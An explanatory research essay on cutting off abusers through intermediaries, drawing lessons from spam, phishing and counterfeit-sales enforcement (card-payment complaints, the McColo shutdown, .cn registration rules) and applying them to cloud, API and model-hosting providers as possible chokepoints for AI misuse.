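# Cutting off AI misuse through cloud, API and hosting providers: lessons from spam, phishing and counterfeit sales

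## What is a chokepoint, and how can one tell whether closing it worked?

People who misuse artificial intelligence rarely own everything they use. They rent servers, buy access to models, download model files, put up websites and take payments, and at each step a company could refuse to serve them. These companies are intermediaries, businesses whose services an abuser needs but which do not commit the abuse themselves. Police, regulators and brand owners were asking intermediaries to refuse service long before AI became a concern. Banks, web hosts and domain name sellers sometimes refused service to people behind email spam, phishing (the theft of passwords through fake websites) and counterfeit goods, and researchers measured what followed.

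The strategy depends on finding a chokepoint, which is a service that many abusers need, that few companies supply, and that is slow or costly to replace. The last condition is the hardest to check, because finding out what an abuser would do without those suppliers takes more work than counting them.

### One spam purchase, from email to parcel

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam sales from end to end. They collected close to a billion links that spammers advertised between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them, and placed more than 100 orders.

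One spam email in their data advertised a shop called Pharmacy Express. It came on 27 October from Grum, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that sends spam on command), and showed pictures of pills with their prices. Clicking it sent the browser to a domain name ending in .ru. A registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered the name nine days earlier. A registry runs each ending, such as .ru, .cn or .com. A machine in China translated the name into a numerical address, and a server in Brazil sent back the shop's pages. At checkout, the shop passed the buyer to a payment page on a machine in Turkey. The buyer's bank then paid Azerigazbank in Baku, the shop's acquiring bank (the bank that accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf). Ten days later, the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

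The spammer probably handled very little of this. By 2010 most spammers advertised for an affiliate programme, an organisation that runs shops and payments and pays outsiders a commission, typically 30 to 50%, on the sales they bring in. Pharmacy Express was a brand of Mailien, an affiliate programme based in Russia.

The value chain of an abusive act is the full sequence of services that turns it into money or another result. Each link is a place to intervene. The registrar could suspend the domain name, the host could disconnect the server, and the bank could close the merchant's account. A takedown is a supplier's removal of a website, domain name, server or file. Abusers prepare for takedowns, and some pay extra for bulletproof hosting, whose sellers promise to ignore complaints.

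### What a lost supplier costs the abuser

To compare the links, Levchenko and colleagues proposed a simple measure of harm. Losing a supplier costs an abuser the price of an equivalent replacement plus the income forgone while replacing it. Together these make up the switching cost. Over a year, the harm is

number of losses × (replacement price + days lost × daily income).

Suppose an operation earns $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and defenders attack either its domain names or its merchant accounts. The table uses invented figures to show how much the effects of attacking these two links can differ.

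| | Domain names | Merchant accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in a year | 100 | 10 |
| Replacement price, each | $1 | $20,000 |
| Days without income, each | 0.1 | 14 |
| Total replacement cost | $100 | $200,000 |
| Total income forgone | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Total harm | $10,100 | $340,000 |
| Share of yearly income | about 3% | about 93% |

Taking down ten times as many domains as merchant accounts does about a thirtieth of the damage. Nearly all the harm from losing domains is downtime, so an operator who keeps spare names can switch at once and cut the loss to $100. Spare merchant accounts would save the $140,000 in lost income, but the operator would still owe $200,000 for the accounts, or 55% of income. A profitable business can absorb the closure of one merchant account, which costs this operation $34,000, or about 9% of its annual income, but ten closures would probably put it out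 of business.

Levchenko and colleagues could not put exact figures on these costs for real spammers, but they argued that the differences were large enough to rank them. Many domain names cost under a dollar each in bulk. Bulletproof hosting on a shared machine started at about $30 a month, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But opening a merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no middleman who would supply one in under five days. They also wanted defenders to weigh the harm an intervention does to the abuser against the effort it takes, since one that needs hundreds of companies to cooperate may not be worth it.

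### Why concentration is not enough

A supplier with many abusive customers is a chokepoint only if those customers would struggle to replace it. In the 2010 data, a single registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, and over 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 IP addresses. But spammers could easily replace a host, since there were thousands of other hosting companies, millions of hijacked machines could do the same job, and a new server was available on demand. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, and the alternatives were few and slow to arrange.

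Clayton, Moore and Christin (2015), in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration*, reviewed a decade of findings that abuse is concentrated and asked why. Sometimes the cause is structural. For instance, criminals have trouble getting paid, so they use the few payment channels that will accept them. Often the cause is weaker. Many criminals may use the same registrar only because it is cheap. Abuse also builds up at hosts that ignore complaints, because other hosts remove it, even if nobody chose those hosts deliberately. A single busy gang can also make its own habits look typical of all criminals. In 2007 and 2008, one group sent about two-thirds of all phishing links.

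Abuse can look concentrated only because of how the data were collected. Many academic studies of phishing relied on PhishTank, a public list that included about 40% of all phishing links but all of those aimed at PayPal customers. A researcher who did not know this would overstate how heavily phishers targeted PayPal.

Clayton and colleagues therefore want anyone who proposes an intervention to show that the concentration is real, explain what holds it in place, predict how the criminals will respond, and check that the people who would have to act are willing. Many proposals fail on the prediction. If criminals choose a registrar only for its low prices, turning them away raises their costs slightly and scatters them among its competitors, where investigators may find them harder to follow.

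Careful researchers can disagree about whether a link is scarce. Levchenko and colleagues saw no clear bottleneck in the supply of goods and guessed that suppliers were plentiful. Later work cited by Clayton and colleagues traced the stock of about half the unlicensed online pharmacies in its survey to at most nine production facilities. Production may be this concentrated because convincing fake pills require expensive and tightly controlled equipment. The earlier guess is weaker evidence, because Levchenko and colleagues had ordered only a few distinct products.

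### When the law should make a company refuse

Willingness is a problem of its own, because an intermediary often earns money from abusive customers and suffers none of the harm. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when the law should step in. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had lawyers and accountants in mind, whose clients cannot easily commit certain frauds without them. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the framework over to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions:

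1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Private companies have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever other suppliers the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest customers who face delays, intrusive questions or a mistaken refusal.

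Spam pharmacies easily meet the condition about penalties, since a court in one country has little power over a programme run from another. The reliability condition is much harder to meet because of the switching-cost problem. A legal duty on one host achieves little if another host takes the customer. A company may refuse service without a legal duty, but whether its refusal does any good depends on the same condition.

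Kraakman distinguished several roles a gatekeeper can play, and the effort needed to detect misconduct depends on which one the law requires. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns away people who fail some simple test, such as not being on a list of known offenders. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with clients and watches what they do. Zittrain pointed out that a chaperone's duties would be heavy for an online service, which would have to understand and judge everything its users post.

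### Four outcomes, and the data that separate them

After an intermediary refuses service to abusers, there are four possible outcomes. Total abuse may fall and stay down, or fall for a time and recover. It may hold steady because the abusers have moved to another supplier, place or method, which is called displacement. Or the refusal may have little effect on them. The intermediary's own figures are not enough to distinguish the first three outcomes, because abuse of its service falls in all of them.

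| Outcome | Abuse at the supplier that acted | Total abuse soon after | Total abuse much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting reduction | Falls | Falls | Still below the earlier trend |
| Temporary reduction | Falls | Falls | Back to the earlier trend |
| Displacement | Falls | About the same, with a rise elsewhere | About the same |
| No effect | Little change, or a quick return | About the same | About the same |

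In practice, closing a chokepoint often eliminates some of the abuse and moves the rest elsewhere. Suppose a host serves 40 of the 100 scam sites on some subject and removes them all, but 30 new ones open on other hosts within a month. The host can truthfully report 40 removals, although the total has fallen by only 10.

Telling the outcomes apart requires a baseline from before the intervention, a measure of the total and a long enough follow-up. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened after the FBI seized 49 domains in December 2022. The domains belonged to the largest "booters", websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee until its connection fails, an attack known as distributed denial of service (DDoS). How successful the operation looked depended on what was counted. Over half the seized sites came back, with a median absence of one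 day, but traffic to the returned sites was down by 80 to 90%. The number of attacks worldwide, the measure that matters to victims, fell temporarily, by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most.

Vu and colleagues used several separate records of attacks because each captures only part of the traffic. The records began in July 2021, so they included the previous Christmas for comparison. Attacks rise over the holidays, when more people are playing online games, and police tend to time their operations to match. Anyone who compared only December with January might credit the police with a drop that would have happened anyway when the holidays ended.

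A baseline also has to account for what would have happened without the intervention. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and only that comparison shows an effect. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped.

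Two examples from file sharing suggest that closing a chokepoint can fail to stop misuse. When some file-hosting sites adopted stricter measures against piracy, uploaders appeared to move to less cooperative sites, according to research that Clayton and colleagues summarise. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain judged that the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution or use of such software, because the newest versions often needed no central service that anyone could shut down.

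Displacement is sometimes useful, because each forced move adds to the abuser's costs, and enough moves can make a low-margin business unprofitable. But displacement can also make the problem worse. After police closed Silk Road, an anonymous drug market, copycats multiplied and the trade became harder to disrupt.

### The AI supply chain

AI misuse has its own value chain, which starts with compute providers, the companies that rent out servers and AI chips. Most are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds power in AI supply chains, describes nearly all AI deployments as dependent on such suppliers.

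An API provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a model on its own or rented servers and sells access over the internet. A customer's software identifies itself with a secret code called an API key, and anyone who obtains the key can use the account. There are also reseller networks, groups of accounts whose operators sell access to people the provider does not know or would refuse.

Other developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. People usually get them from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, which offers models made by others and sometimes runs them. Anyone who builds a product on a model then needs a web host, a domain name, a way to take payments and perhaps a place in an app store, like any other online business.

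One company can fill several of these positions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. More often, a product combines parts from several firms, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that this makes it less clear who is responsible for what. Gatekeeping is then difficult in practice because the company that can see the misuse may not be the one that can stop it.

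The main kinds of misuse rely on different parts of the chain:

- Fraudsters use models to write convincing messages, imitate voices and invent identities.
- Hackers use them to find flaws in software, write malicious code and carry out intrusions.
- Nudify apps make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, and some offenders generate images of child sexual abuse.
- Propagandists produce fake posts and personas in bulk.
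- People seeking biological or chemical weapons may ask a model for technical help.
- Competitors may copy a model against its owner's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

A commercial nudify app is much like Pharmacy Express. It has to attract strangers, keep a website running and collect many small payments, so the cost test applies almost unchanged. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages collects the money elsewhere, so closing the chatbot account does not stop the payments. A government's hackers may sell nothing, so losing a supplier hurts them through delays and failed operations, which outsiders can seldom measure.

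Several researchers have proposed that compute providers act as gatekeepers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is and sometimes what the customer wants the service for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a review of ways to govern AI models in use, accepts the logic but doubts that it transfers easily to API providers. Checks on people who train large models involve a few identifiable customers with long jobs. An API provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and inspecting each one intrudes much further on privacy. A compute provider can often just screen customers at the start, as Kraakman's "bouncer" does, but an API provider has to keep monitoring them, more like his "chaperone".

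The reliability condition is hardest to meet with open-weight models. Ansari notes that rules aimed only at the large cloud companies leave these models ungoverned. Someone who has already downloaded a capable model and owns a suitable computer needs neither an API account nor a rented server, much as file sharers after Grokster needed no central service. If that person also has no customers, there may be no intermediary that could refuse them service.

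## Did cutting off payments stop spam and counterfeit sales?

Around 2010, nearly all customers of illegal online pharmacies and counterfeit software sellers paid by card. From late 2011, brand owners and card networks tried to close the sellers' merchant accounts. They shut down much of the trade in counterfeit software, at least for some months, and made illegal online pharmacies more expensive to run. Sales of fake luxury goods were harder to stop, even though three banks handled nearly all the payments. Researchers tracked what happened to particular sellers but did not measure total spam or total counterfeit sales.

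### Who can stop a card payment

A card payment involves five parties: the buyer, the bank that issued the buyer's card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant, and the merchant's acquiring bank. The merchant sends the card number and the price to the acquiring bank, which passes the request through the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the buyer's balance, the merchant's country and a code for the type of business, then refuses the payment or sets the money aside. The money usually moves about a day later, in a batch with other payments.

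In practice, there are often more companies in between. A payment processor may handle the messages, and a sales agent may find and manage merchants for the bank. Some firms collect payments for many small merchants through a single account.

The acquiring bank can close a merchant's account, and so can a middleman who supplied it. Visa and Mastercard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, and they enforce this through the bank. They can fine a bank that keeps a merchant who breaks this rule and, as a last resort, stop the bank from offering merchant accounts.

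Opening a new merchant account takes days or weeks because the acquiring bank is liable for its merchants' sales. If buyers demand refunds months later and the merchant has vanished, the bank pays. It therefore investigates the business first, and the card network and the processor have to be satisfied too. Many banks refuse pharmacies and other "high-risk" businesses outright. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a middleman serving such businesses might charge 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop could pay under 2%. The bank or middleman also commonly holds back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days as security.

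This holdback makes a closure very expensive. A programme with 10% withheld for 180 days always has 18 days' worth of sales held at the bank, and it can lose all of that after a complaint of criminality. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the spam studies, estimated that pharmacy programmes kept only 10 to 20% of their sales as net revenue. He gave the figure in a comment under an article by Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about cybercrime. At those margins, losing the holdback costs a programme three to six months of profit.

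### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues used a new prepaid Visa card for each test purchase, and the card issuer gave them the payment records. Of 120 attempts, 76 were authorised, and just 13 acquiring banks handled them. Payments for most herbal remedies and replica goods went through one bank in St Kitts and Nevis. Most pharmacy programmes used a bank in Azerbaijan or one in Latvia. Two banks, one in Latvia and one in Russia, handled all the software payments.

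The researchers extrapolated from 76 payments to find that three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods. They matched each advertised website to an affiliate programme and assumed that a programme used the same bank for all its shops, which their purchases confirmed with two small exceptions. The 95% is therefore a share of spam advertising, not of revenue. A programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little counts for more than one that sent little spam but had loyal customers.

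Orders over the next four months gave some support to the idea that willing banks were scarce. Many programmes still used the same bank. Most of those that had moved had gone to another bank in the original group, and the only new bank was also in Azerbaijan. Sellers who could choose freely among the world's thousands of banks would probably have spread out more. But few had yet been forced to move, so it was still unclear what they would do under pressure.

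### What happened after brand owners complained

The pressure came within a year. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. A bank now needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new high-risk online merchants. Brand owners, payment companies and the White House had also agreed on a faster way to handle complaints. In September 2011, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade group whose members include Apple and Procter & Gamble, announced a portal where members could report sellers.

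A complaint starts with a test purchase, because the payment record shows which merchant account received the money. The brand owner takes this evidence to the card network, which warns the acquiring bank. The bank can contest the complaint; otherwise, it has to stop the sales or face rising fines. "Merchant banks just roll over," Savage said in iTnews' *Visa threatens banks over spammer accounts*. The process doesn't require a court order, and the test purchase may cost only a few tens of dollars.

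McCoy and colleagues placed orders throughout this period. Over about two years they made 676 attempts, of which 429 succeeded, with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold counterfeit software. Thirty acquiring banks handled the payments. The researchers also learned the dates and targets of about 170 complaints against more than 25 of the programmes. This gave them a natural experiment, in which outside events, rather than the researchers, create the groups to compare.

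An account named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had one account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when complaints named both in November 2011. Within two months it had stopped using them and opened a new account at each of the same two banks. A second round of complaints apparently ended those too, and PharmCash moved to two large Chinese banks.

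To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked at the next order from the same programme for every merchant account that had gone out of use.

| Next order from the programme | Account had a complaint | Account had no known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further order succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |
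| Total accounts | 48 | 185 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but they made little difference to whether a seller could still take payments. The failure rate was 21% after a complaint and 18% without one. Among pharmacies, it was lower after a complaint, at 4 of 32 accounts (13%) against 26 of 141 (18%). Software programmes account for the whole increase, failing in 6 of 16 cases (38%) after a complaint and 8 of 44 (18%) without one. The software gap is weak evidence by itself, because with so few accounts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in nine.

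The most direct effect of a complaint is to end an account that might have lasted much longer. One pharmacy programme, 33Drugs, used a single account in Latvia for over a year. The table leaves out this effect, so taken alone it seems to show only that sellers moved from one bank to the next. The comparison group had also been under pressure. One Latvian bank had dropped nearly all such merchants in February 2011, another was caught up in a banking crisis that November, and some accounts may have received complaints that the researchers never heard about. These problems would make complaints look less effective than they were. Complaints could also look more effective than they were, because a seller who recognised a test buyer might refuse the order while still serving real customers.

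The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One large software maker, which the researchers do not name, had pursued every programme that sold counterfeit software and every new account those programmes opened. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated commercial software.) On a Russian-language forum, one participant wrote that the sun was setting on the business. A message a week later read, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed".

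Programmes had little reason to invent such news, because they depended on advertisers to bring in customers, and an advertiser who heard that payments were failing would send those customers elsewhere. Still, OEMPay described its closure as temporary, and a few programmes kept selling. The researchers stopped placing orders in mid-2012, so they could observe the slump for only about eight months.

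McCoy and colleagues concluded that reliable banking is scarce and "highly fragile to disruption" when someone targets it carefully. The evidence mostly supports this conclusion for counterfeit software. Their explanation is that banks could expect complaints to ruin any account they opened for these sellers, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take them. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion for pharmacies, where complaints were less thorough, programmes were more numerous and more profitable, and most programmes found another bank.

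The moves were still costly. A pharmacy manager quoted by Krebs on Security described fines of $25,000 for every domain that offered Viagra or another protected brand. The manager said that every sizeable programme had paid more than $100,000 in fines and that some banks had abandoned the trade. Savage commented under the article that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled and that two programmes had "basically shut down". One of them had reportedly stopped paying its advertisers that August, after years of being among the most dependable in the business.

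### How sellers adapted, and what it cost them

The sellers' first defence was to keep test buyers out. Over two years, 14 pharmacy programmes telephoned the researchers to confirm their orders. Some programmes demanded scans of a driving licence and bank card, and one asked for a prescription. Others blocked cards issued by certain banks, so the researchers had to find several card suppliers.

These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began asking for photo identification in January 2012, an advertiser complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero. Another said only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programmes avoided the problem by serving only existing customers, but in earlier research repeat orders had made up at most about 30% of sales. Such a programme would give up most of its income and gradually lose its remaining customers.

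Sellers' second response was to disguise the payments. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy transactions carried the correct code for the type of business. After Visa singled out those codes for scrutiny, sellers began to pass off their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by mid-2012 close to 70% of transactions carried a false code. One programme selling software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were risky because a false code breaks the network's rules whatever the merchant sells. A bank that noticed could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain, and the penalties could be large.

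Miscoding also weakened an alternative that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed, in which American issuing banks would refuse certain types of online purchase from the few acquiring banks that served spammers. The issuing banks could update their blacklist faster than a seller could open a new account, and they had already blocked some gambling payments in a similar way. But a filter that relies on the business code misses a pharmacy coded as a grocer.

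Sellers could also stop offering the product that had prompted the complaint. Only a brand's owner had standing to complain that a shop was selling it without permission. During the software campaign, two programmes removed the complaining company's products, carried on pirating other companies' products, and kept their banks. Pharmacies tried something similar in 2012 by replacing Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent. This meant giving up their best-known products, and many American buyers may not have known what sildenafil was.

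Finally, some programmes stopped using cards and tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. According to Savage, sales fell to about a tenth of their previous level because American consumers would not use unfamiliar ways to pay. At Glavmed, a large pharmacy programme, cards had brought in 96% of revenue. A seller can get a Bitcoin address at once for almost nothing, but switching to Bitcoin meant losing customers who never came back, because it was not an equivalent replacement for a card.

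Savage expected exceptions where buyers were frightened or highly motivated. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer until its owner pays, will learn to use an unfamiliar payment method, and so will people looking for oxycodone, an addictive painkiller. Online gambling survived the loss of card payments in the United States because committed players stayed, though casual ones left. A later study of payments in the illegal wildlife trade, *Cut the Purse Strings* (Horsley, 2018), broadly fits this pattern. It describes cryptocurrency as important in online markets for drugs and weapons but finds no significant use of it by wildlife traders, who had easier options.

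Savage's tenfold estimate dates from 2012, when very few shoppers had used Bitcoin. Far more people own cryptocurrency now, so losing card payments would probably cost a seller less. It would probably still cost something, because buyers can dispute a card payment if the goods never arrive but usually cannot reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. The loss also depends on the customers. A nudify app's customers, for example, may be more casual than a drug market's.

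### Why the same method struggled with luxury goods

Damon McCoy, who had led the 2012 study, next worked with a lawyer and four luxury brands to trace payments for fake goods. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016) reported on about 300 purchases made over nearly 18 months. Three state-owned banks had handled the payments for 97% of them: the Bank of China, the Bank of Communications and the Agricultural Bank of China.

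The trade was as concentrated as spam had been in 2010, and complaints still got accounts closed. But the sellers returned immediately, often with the same web address and the same bank, McCoy said in WUSF's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016). In the earlier study, by contrast, the next order after a complaint about an account went through the same bank in only 5 of 48 cases. A seller whose bank will take it back avoids most of the burden of switching to a new one.

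The card networks also had less power over these banks. An internal Visa document listed fines of $5,000 to $200,000, which may worry a small Latvian bank but mean little to one of the largest banks in the world. McCoy thought Visa could not push the Chinese banks too hard because they did a lot of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market. In Kraakman's terms, the gatekeeper was able to stop the misconduct but had too little incentive to do so.

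Lawsuits did not make up for this. The Bank of China refused American court orders to freeze suspected counterfeiters' money or disclose their accounts, arguing that Chinese law forbade both. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese banks a haven for Web counterfeits* (2015) describes a case in which Gucci traced $530,000 to accounts at the bank. The bank would not freeze the money for Gucci but secretly froze over $890,000 belonging to the same suspects to cover its own legal costs.

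By then, specialists had made it easier to replace an account. In the talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy (2016) described "rogue payment facilitators", firms that arrange card payments for counterfeiters. They set up shell companies and open merchant accounts in the shell companies' names, as McCoy explained in APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. They also screen out suspected test buyers and share blacklists of them with one another. A shop that would once have needed weeks to open an account could rent access to an existing one, and the facilitator could spread the expense of opening it over many shops.

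### The card networks' later programmes

The IACC's portal grew into a permanent programme called RogueBlock, which now includes Mastercard, Visa, PayPal, American Express and Western Union. After each report, the coalition makes a test purchase, checks that acting will not disrupt a police investigation and looks for other accounts held by the same seller. By May 2015 the programme had helped to close over 4,900 accounts that served 200,000 websites, about 40 per account. Closing an account can therefore be much more efficient than pursuing its websites one by one.

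It is hard to tell from these numbers whether counterfeit sales fell, because a seller who opens five accounts in succession and loses them all adds five to the total. The count also seems to have stalled. Horsley gave it as 5,000 accounts in 2018, and IACC's *RogueBlock* page still lists "over 5,000". Either closures slowed sharply after 2015 or the coalition stopped updating the figure. A later summary by the IACC (2023) refers only to "thousands" of closures, along with tens of thousands of removals from online marketplaces and over 9,000 referrals to the police. Horsley considered it impossible to track the total volume of counterfeit sales accurately, so there is no reliable sales trend to compare with these counts.

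Horsley also explains why the method may not work for other trades. RogueBlock depends on sellers needing merchant accounts, a few payment companies serving most of those sellers, and banks making new accounts hard to open. Wildlife traders use many payment methods in different countries. Some may need only an ordinary bank account, which is much easier to replace.

Card networks have since put more of the responsibility on acquiring banks. Visa began enforcing a new monitoring programme in October 2025, and Mastercard's revised rules took effect in January 2026, according to Total Retail's *Compliance Countdown*. Visa's programme judges banks by the fraud reports and payment disputes their merchants generate. Mastercard (2025) also advises banks to check new applicants against a database of merchants other banks have dropped. That could help banks catch sellers who return under the same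 name, but a new shell company with a different owner on paper may still get through.

Fraud reports and disputes are good at exposing shops that cheat their customers. Visa (2025) says it has worked with banks and police to dismantle more than 25,000 scam merchants. But people who knowingly buy a fake handbag, or pills without a prescription, are often satisfied and have no reason to dispute the payment. Moiseienko (2020), in *Understanding Financial Crime Risks in E-Commerce*, makes this point about transaction laundering, in which a seller conceals illegal sales behind an apparently legal business. In one case, a payment company discovered that a customer registered as an art dealer was selling drugs. Test purchases can expose a shop that is only a front, but they are less useful when the legal business is real and lets someone else use its account. Moiseienko found no reliable estimate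 of how common this is.

Even openly fraudulent shops still find ways to take payments. PaymentsJournal reported that BogusBazaar, a network of fake shops that sent buyers cheap counterfeits or nothing, took payments through PayPal, Stripe and card processors. Researchers have not repeated the 2012 study for the newer programmes, which would mean tracing payments before and after a wave of closures. Without that evidence, the closures show that enforcement is happening, but not that counterfeiters are selling less.

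### When lawful sellers lose their payments

Banks that fear punishment may also turn away honest merchants. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors over customers it suspected of fraud. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, reported anecdotal evidence that acquiring banks were dropping more merchants than they otherwise would. Some asked their sales agents to cancel accounts that showed any potential problem. Such caution is reasonable for a bank that earns little from a small merchant and could pay a large fine for keeping the wrong one, but it harms the merchants who are dropped.

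In July 2025 the same caution affected thousands of legal video games and other works. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, asked payment companies in an open letter to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, soon removed many adult titles and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks.

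Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, hid all its adult works from search and browsing while it reviewed them. It said it had to act quickly to protect its ability to take payments. This also affected developers whose work had nothing to do with the campaign's complaint. About a week later, Itch.io began to restore free works, but paid ones needed a processor willing to handle them.

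The companies disagreed about who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, despite a request. It said payment processors had rejected Steam's policy of selling legal games and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts could be true, because a card network can write a vague rule and leave banks and processors to guess what it forbids. Banks and processors are safer if they guess too strictly. A developer who loses sales as a result has no obvious place to appeal.

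Complaints about counterfeits are much narrower. The brand owner has to identify a product, buy it and trace the account that took the money, and the bank can contest the claim. These requirements let pirates keep their banks by dropping one company's software, but they also protect shops that have done nothing wrong. Collective Shout did not have to meet any of them, and it could affect far more sellers at once because everyone on a marketplace depends on the same few payment companies. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, lost its card processor the same year over sexual content.

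Payment companies could reduce this harm if, before closing a merchant's account, they required evidence about particular sales, stated which rule the merchant had broken and allowed an appeal. These steps would slow them down, and the software campaign worked partly because it was fast. The delay is easier to justify when the goods are legal and the complaint is about taste or reputation than when a test purchase has already shown that a shop sells counterfeits.

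## Did removing hosts and domain names stop spam and counterfeit shops?

Before anyone tried to cut off spammers' card payments, defenders targeted their servers and domain names. Both are cheap and quick to replace, and researchers mostly found that losing them did little lasting harm. The loss of one hosting company cut the world's spam by about two-thirds, but the volume recovered in about four months. After the rules on one country's domain names became stricter, spammers moved to another country's. Counterfeiters who lost a shop's address usually had a new one within days or weeks.

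### The host that six botnets shared

McColo was a hosting company in California. Some of its customers ran fake pharmacies or stored images of child sexual abuse, and others used its servers to control six major botnets. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected it to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

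The hijacked computers that sent the spam were elsewhere and stayed infected, but they had lost contact with the servers that controlled what they sent. Spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level, according to reports at the time.

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, using records from the five weeks before McColo was disconnected and almost two weeks after. Spam fell sharply, and the daily total became much steadier. It had swung wildly before the disconnection, which suggests that a few large senders accounted for much of the spam.

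In a post of the same title on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, Clayton asked whether the disconnection had removed only the spam that was easy to block. Like many providers, this one used quick checks to reject some mail before a slower filter examined the content of the rest. The check for nonexistent addresses had rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day before the disconnection, and rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards. Mail from blacklisted senders also fell more steeply than spam as a whole.

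But the spam that got past the quick checks fell too. Before the disconnection, these checks together stopped between 32% and 56% of all spam, depending on the day, and afterward they stopped about 43%. If total spam fell by 60%, every 100 messages before the disconnection became 40 afterward, and the number reaching the content filter fell from between 44 and 68 to about 23.

The provider's customers may have noticed less change than the headlines implied. The number of messages that passed as legitimate stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 million on most weekdays throughout. That count includes any spam that fooled the filters, so it should have dropped if McColo's botnets had been getting many messages through, although a small drop could have gone unnoticed within so wide a range.

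Spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, according to data from Google's Postini division reported in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009). It had grown by an average of 1.2% a day since January, a rate that almost triples volume in three months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found some reduction in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but also found that the total had recovered.

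If spam climbed steadily from a third of its old level back to its full level over those four months, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That is a good result for a decision by two companies, but it would be hard to repeat. The botnets' operators had put their control servers in one place because McColo tolerated them, and other hosts could house the servers too. Google's analysts thought spammers were already changing their methods so that losing one host would disrupt them less in the future.

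### What happened when .cn names became expensive

China's domain registry gave spammers more warning. In 2007 and 2008, it let people buy a .cn name for one yuan, about 10 to 15 US cents, with very little paperwork. Spammers bought large numbers of them and abandoned each one once it was blacklisted. On 14 December 2009, the registry began to require paper documents, which registrars had to validate. It also restricted purchases by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

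Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), tracked domain names from three collections of spam and a blacklist, and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. Spammers' new .cn registrations almost disappeared within days. Spammers had rarely bought .ru names, but they then registered a burst of them, and from mid-January they were buying as many .ru names as they had once bought .cn names.

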